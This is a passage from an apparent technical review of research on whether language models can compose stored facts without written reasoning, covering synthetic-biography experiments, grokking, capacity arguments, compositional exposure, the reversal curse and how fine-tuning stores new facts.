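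Varied wording alone probably doesn't explain these results. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) mathematically analysed a simplified model whose pretraining states each fact in K wordings, drawn from a pool of R, and whose fine-tuning includes questions about N facts. Stored facts can remain inaccessible in this model if N × K is not much larger than R, because the questions then cover too few of the wordings. In the basic biographies, K is 1, N is 50,000 people and R is about 50 per attribute, so the coverage looks ample, yet extraction failed. The theory doesn't cover what the probes found, because each of its sentences contains a single fact, so the model has no earlier attributes to rely on.

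The work city comes close to a two-hop question, because it follows from the employer. In one version of the dataset, each person had five biographies with the full name in every sentence but the attributes in a fixed order. Before any attribute had appeared, the probe could read the first token of the employer with 98.1% accuracy, but that of the work city with only 58.8%. Once the biography had named the employer, the figure for the city was 99.9%. About 380 people worked for each company, so the model had many chances to learn where each company is. If it could silently get from Anya to Meta Platforms to Menlo Park, the figure for the city should have been close to that for the employer from the beginning. (Other researchers have added friends and enemies to such biographies in order to ask full two-hop questions.)

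### Retrieving two attributes, or part of one

Part 3.2 begins with questions that need no computation. Using the version just described, the researchers fine-tuned a model to give two attributes in one answer. The model was almost always right when it had to name the employer and then the work city, because writing the employer first worked as a very short chain of thought. Accuracy fell sharply when it had to give them in the opposite order.

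Models also had trouble with parts of an attribute. They could give Anya's full birth date but fail when asked only for the year. In the biographies, the month and day always come before the year, so a model can learn to produce the year only after writing the month and day.

### Is the birth month even?

"Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" has the same structure as the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If r₁ maps a person to their birth month and r₂ maps a month to "yes" or "no", the answer is r₂(r₁(Anya)):

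r₁(Anya) = October

r₂(October) = yes, because October is the tenth month

October is the bridge entity. The second hop is a rule covering all twelve months, whereas in the usual two-hop question it is a fact about a single entity. The biographies contain no information about which months are even, so the model has to infer the rule from fine-tuning examples about other people. For example, Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg was born in September, so the answer for her is "no".

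Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model trained on five shuffled biographies per person. When asked, it could give the birth date of nearly every held-out person. They fine-tuned it on up to 50,000 people to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, then tested it on 50,000 others. In one condition, the training examples gave only the final answer. In the other, half of the examples stated the month first as a chain of thought ("October. Yes."), and the researchers tested the model with and without a chain of thought.

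After training on the answers for 10,000 people, or about 830 per month, the no-CoT model was right 75.9% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. If x is the share of people for whom it combined month and rule, and it guessed for the rest, then

x + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.759

and x is about 0.52. So it succeeded for about half of the people, although twelve well-chosen examples would in principle be enough to learn the rule. With CoT, accuracy was 94.2%, and most of the errors that remained came from writing the wrong month.

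The researchers also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about these scores. The results below are for models that had not yet trained on any other questions:

| Task (people in training) | Baseline | Trained and tested without CoT | Trained with some CoT, tested without | Trained with some CoT, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? (10,000) | 50.0% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
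| Is the birth month even? (50,000) | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Score of the major (50,000) | 1.0% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Remainder of that score after division by 5 (50,000) | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? (50,000) | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? (50,000) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
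| Difference between the two scores (50,000) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that CoT examples in training don't help a model that must later answer without CoT. That is roughly true for the majors, but the examples produced a small gain for even months. Training the model first to answer ordinary recall questions about the biographies helped even less. With 10,000 people, it scored 76.4% on the even-month task after that training and 75.9% without it.

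The high accuracy on the score itself is surprising, because that question also takes two steps, from the person to the major and from the major to its number. The researchers treat the score as a mere rephrasing of the major, but formally the question is as much a composition as the one about the remainder, on which the model did hardly better than guessing. The difference may be because each score belongs to one major, so a training example identifies exactly which major the model should have retrieved. A remainder of 3 fits 20 different majors, which gives the model much less to learn from.

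### Comparing people and searching backwards

To answer a comparison question, a model must retrieve a fact about each person and then apply a rule to compare the two facts. The baseline for questions about birth months is above 50% because "no" is also the right answer when two people share a month.

With 50,000 training people, comparing majors without CoT was almost impossible. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 5 million invented people, a larger network and up to 2.5 million people in the training half. They describe the result as barely better than guessing, but their detailed figures are higher, with 69.7% for deciding which major is luckier. Only accuracy on the exact difference between two scores stayed near chance, at 1.2%, and CoT raised it to 78.9%. Silent manipulation was possible for most of the tasks, but very inefficient.

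The models failed completely at only one task, inverse search, which is another case of the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li gave a model all six of a person's attributes and asked for the first name. Accuracy on held-out people was close to zero, even with shuffled rewritings of the biographies and with questions mixed into the initial training. It improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name, so that the search was no longer backwards.

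### What correct recall leaves open

Correct recall of a fact in its trained wording is weak evidence that a model can use the fact in any other way. One model could recite nearly all the facts but answer fewer than a tenth of the questions about them. Another answered nearly all the questions but still needed thousands of examples to learn to tell whether a month was even-numbered.

This matters for the fully synthetic test, in which Balesni and colleagues measured perfect recall of single facts using questions from the training data. That score alone would not rule out the kind of failure in Part 3.1, but other features of the experiment nearly do. Each training document contained one fact about one person, so Llama could not have tied Hay's birth city to an earlier attribute. Llama also recalled both facts when it wrote out its reasoning for new questions. It could therefore extract the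 facts, and the failure was in manipulating them.

The even-month results make that failure less surprising. After training on about 830 examples per month, a model could use the month silently for only about half of the people, and Llama had trained on no two-hop examples that went through Hay. But models don't always need many such examples, since Llama used the invented fact about Nadia without any.

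Teaching facts through longer documents requires more care. For example, when details about the couple stood between the facts about Russ and Hay, a model could associate "Showing" with those details as well as with Hay. A tester can guard against this by changing the order of the sentences across versions of a document and checking recall with new questions that contain only the name.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

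Training from scratch gives a researcher more control than fine-tuning does. Allen-Zhu and Li knew how many examples involved October, the order of the facts in each biography, and that no training text contained the answer to a test question. Someone who fine-tunes Llama knows such things only about the fine-tuning data. The model also can't infer anything about a person from their name, because it has seen only names that were assigned at random.

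The chance level is also easier to define with invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer model on similar biographies. Their baseline was the loss of an ideal model that predicts from how common each attribute is, with no information about individuals. They also tested each person's facts in sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person, so simple recitation could not explain its correct answers. When they later fine-tuned the model on new people, it quickly lost facts it had already stored. This could complicate any fine-tuning experiment that relies on natural facts.

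This control makes the data less realistic. The biographies cover six attributes, mention everyone equally often and repeat the same few hundred templates. The model also has to learn how to recall facts while it learns the facts themselves, whereas Llama could already recall facts before anyone taught it about Russ. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the model's loss stayed at the baseline for a long stretch of training, and this stretch was longer when there were more people. The delay disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already learned to recall.

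Zucchet and colleagues argue that small models trained on biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. Part 3.2 includes a rough check on the 2023 version of GPT-4, using real people whose birth dates it could state. When asked directly which of two people was born earlier, GPT-4 was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but for only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910, which is no better than guessing. This fits the results for small models. However, GPT-4 could also be silently retrieving only a rough idea of when each person lived, which would help it compare people born decades apart but hardly help with people born in the same decade.

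Balesni and colleagues see the use of small toy models as a weakness of earlier work on silent reasoning. The main reason for caution may be that these models get little practice in combining facts. If models learn to do this from implications in their pretraining text, as Feng and colleagues suggest, the biographies give them almost nothing to learn from. A model trained on the biographies may therefore fail to combine facts even if the same network could have learned to do so from richer text.

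## How much exposure a fact needs before it can be combined

Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies gave a model almost no practice in combining facts. Other researchers have since added measured amounts of practice to find out how much silent composition requires and which facts need it. A fact or entity gets "compositional exposure" when it appears in a training example that combines facts. A model could read "Hay was born in Showing" a thousand times without any compositional exposure to that fact. If Hay is Russ's spouse, a training example that gives Showing as the birth city of Russ's spouse would provide that exposure.

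### Exposed and unexposed facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on random facts about 2,000 abstract entities. Each entity had 20 facts, each linking it to another entity through one of 200 relations, which made 40,000 one-hop facts. The model trained on all of these facts and on two-hop examples built from only 95% of them. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own.

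The main experiment had 7.2 two-hop examples per exposed fact, about 274,000 in total, so an exposed fact appeared about seven times as a first hop and seven times as a second hop. These examples used 38% of the possible combinations of exposed facts and left the rest for testing.

After about 14,000 updates, the model had learned over 99% of its training examples but had never answered more than 9.2% of the new combinations correctly. The researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new combinations rose to nearly 100%. A jump like this, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking. Accuracy on questions that combined two unexposed facts was still zero after 2 million updates, although the model could answer one-hop questions about those facts.

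The model generalized sooner when it was trained on more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set. Eighteen is close to the maximum, because an exposed fact leads on to only about 19 others, so the training set already contained about 95% of all combinations. Increasing the total amount of data by adding entities, while keeping the number of examples per fact fixed, did not speed up generalization in this way.

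### A second copy in the upper layers

To see what changed during grokking, Wang and colleagues swapped internal vectors between questions and measured how often the answer changed. After grokking, the model worked in two stages: the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity by layer 5, and the layers above used it to retrieve the answer. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already readable but had little influence on the answer. The model was probably relying then on memorized answers to the two-hop examples.

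The researchers attribute the switch from memorization to composition to how much each method has to store. Memorization requires storing 40,000 single facts plus about 274,000 combined ones. Composition requires storing the 40,000 single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of those used as second hops in the upper layers, for a total of at most 80,000. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and so favours the method that needs less storage. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made the switch happen sooner.

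It also explains why the model failed to combine the unexposed facts. They never served as a second hop in training, so training never rewarded the model for storing them in the upper layers. The model still found the bridge entity in these questions, but the upper layers didn't contain the second fact it needed to look up next.

A useful control is a comparison task, in which the model had to compare two entities on some attribute, for example by saying which was younger. This also takes two facts, but a model can retrieve both at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in higher ones, so it needs only one copy of each. After similarly long training, the model could compare facts that had never appeared in a comparison. A model can therefore combine two such facts when retrieving one doesn't depend on first retrieving the other.

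Balesni and colleagues suspected that the fully synthetic test gave Llama too little incentive to compose, and the same arithmetic supports this. Memorizing the answers for the 450 demonstrated triplets meant storing 450 links, while composing them would have meant storing a second copy of 450 birth cities, so composition saved nothing. Llama also trained for only one pass, far too briefly for a small saving to matter.

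### Three ways to answer and their sizes

A model that needs two copies of each fact should reach its storage limit after learning fewer facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, by David Johnston, Sergio Sanz and Nora Belrose, uses this to infer a model's method from how much it can learn. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer stores up to about 2 bits per parameter. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits.

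Suppose that each of N people has R relations to other people, all chosen at random. Johnston and colleagues consider three ways to answer a question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?":

- A table of answers, h(Bob, mother, boss), stores every combination separately and takes N × R² × log₂ N bits.
- One reusable lookup, f(f(Bob, mother), boss), stores every fact once and takes N × R × log₂ N bits. An ordinary transformer can't do this in a single pass.
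- Two separate lookups, f₂(f₁(Bob, mother), boss), store every fact at two depths and take 2 × N × R × log₂ N bits.

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, log₂ N is about 9.97, which gives the following sizes:

| Method | Items to store | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | New questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 289,000 | 2.88 million | 1.44 million | None |
| Two lookups | 34,000 | 339,000 | 169,000 | Those whose first fact has been a first hop in training and whose second fact has been a second hop |
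| One reusable lookup | 17,000 | 169,000 | 85,000 | All those whose two facts it knows |

(Storing the people's names adds about 19,000 parameters to each row. The real dataset also gave each person four properties, such as a birth city, which raise the figures further.)

The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 people. They used each model's loss to calculate how much it had learned under each of the three assumptions. Without CoT, the results fitted the assumption of two lookups far better than either alternative. With CoT, the models learned more than two lookups would allow and came close to the figure for one reusable lookup, as expected when the model can write down the bridge entity.

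The sizes in the table assume that models store 2 bits per parameter, but models trained only on one-hop questions stored about 1.6. Using that figure would make every size a quarter larger. This doesn't change which method fits best, because the methods differ by a factor of two or more, but the researchers don't regard the capacity results as conclusive.

The tests of generalization gave a clearer result. Every fact appeared in a one-hop training question, but the researchers kept certain people, relations or facts out of one position in the two-hop training questions. Without CoT, the models failed whenever a test question put one of these in the position it had been kept out of, but they succeeded when only the complete question was new. Both results are consistent with the models doing two lookups, one for each fact.

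Probing did not confirm that the models do two lookups. If a model looks up Bob's mother before her boss, a probe should be able to read the mother somewhere inside it. But the probes read her barely better than another relation of Bob's that the question hadn't asked about, and no better in models that generalized than in models that had memorized. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that bridge entities were easy to read. A linear probe can miss information stored in an unexpected form, so the result doesn't rule out two lookups, but the evidence for them in these models comes only from capacity and generalization.

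One variation shows that more two-hop practice can hurt. With 4 relations instead of 17, a table of two-hop answers takes only twice as much space as the facts needed for two lookups, instead of 8.5 times as much. The mixture still contained ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question, so each particular two-hop question now appeared 2.5 times as often as each particular one-hop question. Very small models used their capacity to memorize two-hop answers, learned hardly any single facts and never generalized, although they had enough capacity to use two lookups instead.

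### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the need for practice grows with the number of hops. They arranged 500 invented people in five groups of 100 and linked each person to people in the next group through 20 relations. A small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch, saw all these facts and some of the possible questions. The table shows the smallest training set that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions:

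| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of all questions | Training questions per fact in each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 100 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 1,000 |

These numbers are coarse. Three hops failed with 100,000 questions and four hops failed with 1 million, so the thresholds lie between those sizes and the ones that worked. For two hops, 20,000 was the smallest set tested, and fewer might have been enough. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits these numbers, but three points are too few to tell much about the curve's shape.

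Longer chains need more data mainly because their relations can be combined in more ways, 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four-hop questions from the 20,000 examples that had been enough for two hops. Introducing short chains before long ones reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with the length of the chain.

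Large models also do much worse on longer chains of real facts. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three of them correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions without written reasoning, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact. Possible reasons include too little training on long chains and too few layers.

### First hop or second hop

In Wang and colleagues' hardest test, neither fact was exposed, so the models' failure doesn't show which fact needed exposure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), by Jiaran Ye and colleagues, looked at the two positions more closely. Their models first memorized, then combined exposed facts in new ways, and eventually generalized across the two groups of facts. Success on the second hop depended on seeing the relevant combinations in two-hop questions. Training on single facts sped up learning but wasn't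 necessary.

Zhang and colleagues adopted this division and tested all four pairings on data like Wang's, with the same 7.2 two-hop examples per exposed fact. They also trained a looped transformer, which sends its input through the same layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Succeeds | 100% |
| Unexposed | Exposed | Succeeds late in training | 97% |
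| Exposed | Unexposed | Near chance | 97% |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Near chance | 84% |

To explain the second row, the researchers took a two-hop question and replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with the vector that another fact produces for the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, so the model did not yet represent the entity consistently. Later in training, two-hop accuracy rose as the vectors became interchangeable, first for exposed facts and then for unexposed ones. Apparently, an unexposed fact can serve as a first hop once it produces the same internal vector as the exposed facts do.

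In the third row, the first fact is exposed and the bridge entity forms normally, so inconsistent vectors can't explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the upper layers. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. For these questions, the researchers could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the layer-5 vector with a simple linear formula, but the formula worked less well for two-hop questions. Training on a fact by itself thus teaches the upper layers to pass on its answer but not to look it up.

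The looped transformer avoids the problem because a fact stored once is available on both passes. This is close to Johnston's reusable lookup. The model answered most questions with an unexposed second fact without any additional two-hop examples. On natural-language data from Wikidata, it scored 79% when only the second fact was unexposed and 66% when both were. A Llama-style version scored only 54% on the symbolic data when both were unexposed. But the looped model that Zhang and Chen trained lost some of its two-hop ability as training went on.

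Studies disagree on whether a fact must appear as a first hop before a model can use it as one. Johnston and colleagues found that it must, while Zhang and colleagues' models eventually managed without. Spare capacity may explain the difference. An eight-layer network like Zhang's has roughly 57 million parameters, and its 40,000 facts would fit into about 220,000. Johnston's much smaller models were often nearly full, so they might have stored only one copy of a fact that had not appeared as a first hop, perhaps in layers too high for that use. Nobody seems to have tested this, though running the same experiment on larger models would be enough.

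### Friends and enemies in the biographies

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Yannis Karmim and colleagues, studies the same question for facts in ordinary sentences. The researchers took 100,000 invented people with the same six kinds of attributes as Anya Briar Forger and gave each a friend and an enemy, which allows two-hop questions such as "When was X's friend born?"

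The researchers split the people into two halves of 50,000, with friends and enemies only within each half. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on five shuffled biographies of each person. The training data also included text that combined facts about people in one half, the exposed half. This text made up 70% of the training mixture in most conditions. Nobody in the other half appeared in it, even as a bridge entity. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one-hop and two-hop questions about 37,500 of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining 12,500 and on the unexposed half.

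The added text came in nine formats, some in ordinary sentences and some in RDF, a standard notation for writing facts as triples. The text either left out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", or named it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford".

| Added text | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, unexposed people | One-hop, unexposed people |
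|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Single facts in RDF | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| RDF, bridge left out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| RDF, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| RDF, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and RDF, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

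No format helped with the unexposed people. Some made the model worse at recalling their single facts, probably because the added text left less room for their biographies. But forgetting doesn't explain the two-hop failure, because the model scored 1% even when it recalled 97% of the single facts, and 0% on questions for which it had answered both one-hop questions correctly. A model of the same size with Llama's architecture did similarly, scoring at most 78% for the exposed people and at most 2% for the others.

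Karmim and colleagues conclude that compositional exposure in pretraining is necessary for silent composition. Their results fit this, but the success with exposed people may not be composition. The researchers kept two-hop questions about the 12,500 people out of fine-tuning, while the added pretraining text covered the whole exposed half. If that text included the sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," the model could answer the test question by recalling it. The sentences without the bridge added about 70 million tokens, enough to state each of the 800,000 possible two-hop facts about the exposed people several times.

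Memorization would also explain why naming the bridge entity ruined the effect. In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", the model can attach Ashford to Delia without linking the city to Marcus. The scores also suggest memorization. In the best format, the model got 76% of all two-hop questions right but only 60% of those for which it knew both single facts. A model that composed its answers should do better when it knows both facts. Differences between separate runs could explain the gap, but it appears in every format that worked. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% even for the exposed people. The researchers suspect that the added text teaches associations with particular people instead of a reusable method.

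If so, the failure with the unexposed people is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that never learned to compose would fail on everyone whose answers it had not memorized. The small number of relations may be the cause. With only a friend and an enemy, each person has 8 single facts and 16 two-hop facts. Memorizing them all requires storing 24 items, while composing requires up to 16, so composing reduces storage much less than in Wang's experiment. Karmim and colleagues list the use of only two relations as a limitation, along with the small models and the single mixing ratio in each condition. They also leave open whether long documents, which often mention related facts together, could provide the missing exposure.

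### When the model already knows the bridge entity

Llama combined the invented fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with the natural fact about Scala's creator, even though the invented fact had no compositional exposure. This semi-synthetic result contradicts the claim that every fact needs such exposure, at least for models pretrained on ordinary text. It is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' version, in which only the second fact needs exposure, because the fact about Scala's creator may have had it in pretraining.

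Shi provides further evidence that a new first fact needs no practice of this kind. Llama 3 8B scored 17% on his version of the semi-synthetic test, which has 1,380 two-hop questions, after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% when he added a term to the loss, against a realistic ceiling of 67%. The added term applies to phrases that describe the bridge entity, such as the phrase for the place where an invented person works. It pulls the model's vector at the end of the phrase towards the vector that the original model forms when it reads the entity's real name. The training data contained no two-hop examples, but these phrases are half of a two-hop question, so the model did practise getting from a description to the bridge entity. The improvement fits Zhang and colleagues' results, which suggest that a new fact becomes usable once it leads to a vector that the second hop already works with.

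Even the weaker claim doesn't hold everywhere. In Feng and colleagues' SECOND-HOP test, the fact that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo had appeared only on its own, yet OLMo could still use it as a second hop to a considerable extent. Brief fine-tuning had changed the late layers too, so the fact was available there even though no two-hop example had trained the model to store it there. Zhang and colleagues likewise repaired second hops by training the upper layers on single facts in the form of internal vectors. A second hop seems to need a fact that the upper layers can look up. Compositional exposure is one way to produce this, and in ordinary transformers trained from scratch it may be the only one that happens by itself.

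In the fully synthetic test, Llama had neither advantage. It had been trained on only two facts about Hay, so it may not have formed a consistent vector for her, and her birth city had never served as a second hop. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding two-hop examples that go through Hay to her employer but never to her birth city. When Johnston and colleagues tried something similar with models trained from scratch, the models could not use a fact as a second hop if it had never appeared in that position, even when the same person had often been the bridge to other facts. Llama might do better because it had learned in pretraining to use many other people and places as bridges.

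## Whether fine-tuned facts are stored and used like pretraining facts

Llama learned about Scala in pretraining and about Hay in fine-tuning. If the two kinds of training store facts differently, Llama's failure with Hay may be weak evidence about facts that a model learns from ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues give two reasons to think the difference is small. They taught every fact in 30 wordings so that Llama would learn the fact and not just one sentence, and other researchers had found the same unusual weakness, the reversal curse, in facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

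### The reversal curse

A model has the reversal curse when it learns "A is B" but can't infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues found it in GPT-3 and Llama-1 after fine-tuning them on invented facts. The problem appeared across model sizes and families, and adding more wordings of the training sentences did not remove it.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained from scratch on invented biographies, had the same problem. Berglund and colleagues tested facts from ordinary pretraining by asking GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

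GPT-4 has probably read many more sentences that go from Tom Cruise to his mother than from her to him. The gap in accuracy is still evidence that the model stores facts with a direction, because otherwise sentences in either order would help equally with both questions. Pretraining text probably states some of these facts in both orders, which may explain why GPT-4 still gets a third of the reversed questions right.

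A shared weakness is only limited evidence that facts are stored in the same way. All three kinds of training adjust the parameters to predict the next token from earlier ones, so a sentence that goes from A to B teaches the model to predict B from A, but not A from B. Facts learned this way could have the same weakness wherever in the network they are stored. Two-hop questions depend more specifically on which layers can supply a fact and which internal vectors retrieve it.

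### What fine-tuning changes

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. This is one reason to expect a model to store and use fine-tuned facts differently from pretraining facts.

In the main experiment, a small transformer learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count the letter b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model seems to have kept counting a and added one, because it did well only on strings that followed this pattern. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much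 of the model's ability to count a and damaged its ability to count b. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal vectors.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. After 30 updates, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. (Some of the models had not fully stopped writing twists in the first place.)

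These experiments tested skills, and fine-tuning can build on an existing skill like counting, but Llama had no earlier knowledge of Hay's birth city for a wrapper to modify. The wrappers' location doesn't fit well either. Jain and colleagues often found them in the second half of the network, which would be too late for a first hop, yet Llama could use the invented fact about Nadia as a first hop. Feng and colleagues also traced such facts mostly to early and middle layers.

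Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied newly taught facts directly. Many earlier experiments replaced an internal vector, which also erases everything that lower layers have added to it. Nief and colleagues leave the vectors alone and replace parameters while the model reads the prompt. For every component c and token position t, they choose between two versions of the parameters:

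θ_c(t) = θ_c(pretrained) if γ_c(t) = 0

θ_c(t) = θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1

The switch γ can apply the fine-tuned parameters at one word and the original parameters everywhere else. If the model then recalls the new fact, applying the fine-tuned parameters at that word is enough for recall.

The researchers fine-tuned four models, from the Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-2 and Pythia families, on facts about who starred with whom in a film. One dataset had invented films with real actors, one had invented films with invented actors, and one had real films with the casts shuffled. Each dataset contained 1,000 films and about 10,000 training texts. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens, a lenient rule but the same one for all conditions.

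Using the fine-tuned parameters at only two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except these two places gave almost zero accuracy. Nief and colleagues call the two routes enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds the new information to the actor's vector as it reads the name. In recall, it retrieves the information at the last token, just before answering. Sometimes one route was enough. Recall was much stronger in Llama and Gemma than in GPT-2 and Pythia.

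To find out which components recall a fact, the researchers used the reversal curse. They trained one copy of the model on each pair of actors in a single order, so it knew this type of sentence but could not recall the pairs in reverse. They trained another copy on both orders. In Llama and Gemma, the first copy gained most of the second copy's ability to recall the pairs in reverse when the researchers gave it the second copy's MLPs and attention output matrices, at the last token and only in the last quarter of the network.

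Enrichment resembles how models recall natural facts, which also seems to begin at the subject's tokens. The results were similar for real actors, invented actors and shuffled casts, so models show little sign of storing facts about invented people differently. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after Gemma gave a similar pattern, though each route alone was weaker.

All these questions had only one hop, and either route can answer those. Llama's perfect recall of Russ's spouse therefore can't show whether the fact is available early enough to use in a two-hop question. There, a fact that enriches the name early can start a second retrieval, but a fact recalled only in the last quarter of the layers arrives too late.

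### Learning how to retrieve a fact

Fine-tuned facts may also be harder to use because a model has been trained to retrieve them in fewer ways. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning to retrieve facts from learning the facts themselves. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy was trained only on plain statements, and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and labelled entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new countries, using only the form "The capital of X is Y".

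| Test prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first of these prompts matched a form used in training. Both copies had learned the new capitals about equally well, so the differences in the other rows must come from what they learned before training on the new countries. The first copy still scored zero on the list prompt after training four times as long on the new facts. Earlier training with wrong capitals still raised the average for the list prompt and "The capital of X:" to 68%, and earlier training on currencies raised it to 94%, so the benefit of earlier training mostly didn't depend on the particular facts.

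Jang and colleagues traced the effect to the internal vector just before the answer. When they replaced this vector in the list prompt with the one from the statement prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. A vector from a prompt about another country, or even about a currency, worked almost as well. Adding the same vector for every country was enough to raise accuracy to 92.1%.

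The vector also affected learning. In another experiment, the researchers used the same text about the new countries but shifted the vector before each answer towards the one that a different kind of prompt produces. They removed the shift for the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was then 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after training with a random shift.

Pretraining usually presents a well-known fact in many forms, while fine-tuning may use only one. Two facts could therefore be stored in the same way but retrieved by different prompts. The size of this difference depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts without special practice, and the researchers expect larger or instruction-tuned models to behave differently from Pythia.

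Fine-tuning can also teach a fact that the model already partly knows. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They first asked the model for each identifier 50 times with random sampling, and counted the identifier as partly known if at least one answer was right. The model learned the partly known identifiers after 2.9 passes through the data on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it knew 98.4% of the partly known identifiers and 69.7% of the others.

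Judging by these averages, only about 7% of the terms were partly known. Their advantage remained when the researchers allowed for how common they were, which could also have made them easier to learn. The researchers measured this by how often the terms and identifiers appeared in medical papers and how many disease records used them. In any given pass, the model was on average about 2.6 times as likely to learn an identifier it still lacked if that identifier was partly known.

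Fine-tuning on real facts can therefore look more effective than it is, because the model may have already partly learned some of them. Invented facts avoid this problem, but prior learning can't explain the difference between Hay and Nadia, since Llama had learned nothing about either of them before fine-tuning. A difference in learning speed also doesn't show that the facts are stored differently, and the study did not test whether the model could use the new identifiers for anything else.

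### Active and inert facts

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) study which existing facts help a model learn new ones. They call a fact active if it helps the model generalize beyond recalling that fact, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. Natural facts may therefore differ in how usable they are, even when a model recalls them equally well.

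Their method takes a relation that the model already knows, such as the continent of a place, and gives each of its answers a random new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". If e(u) is the original answer for subject u and π assigns the labels, the new relation is π(e(u)):

π(e(Paris)) = π(Europe) = crab

The model learns that the emblem of Italy in an invented novel shows a crab, along with similar facts about other places, but it never sees the rule that the animal depends on the continent. It then has to name the emblems of places that were not in training, such as Munich, which it can do reliably only if it groups places by continent. The new facts don't contradict real facts about these places, because the emblems belong to a fictional setting.

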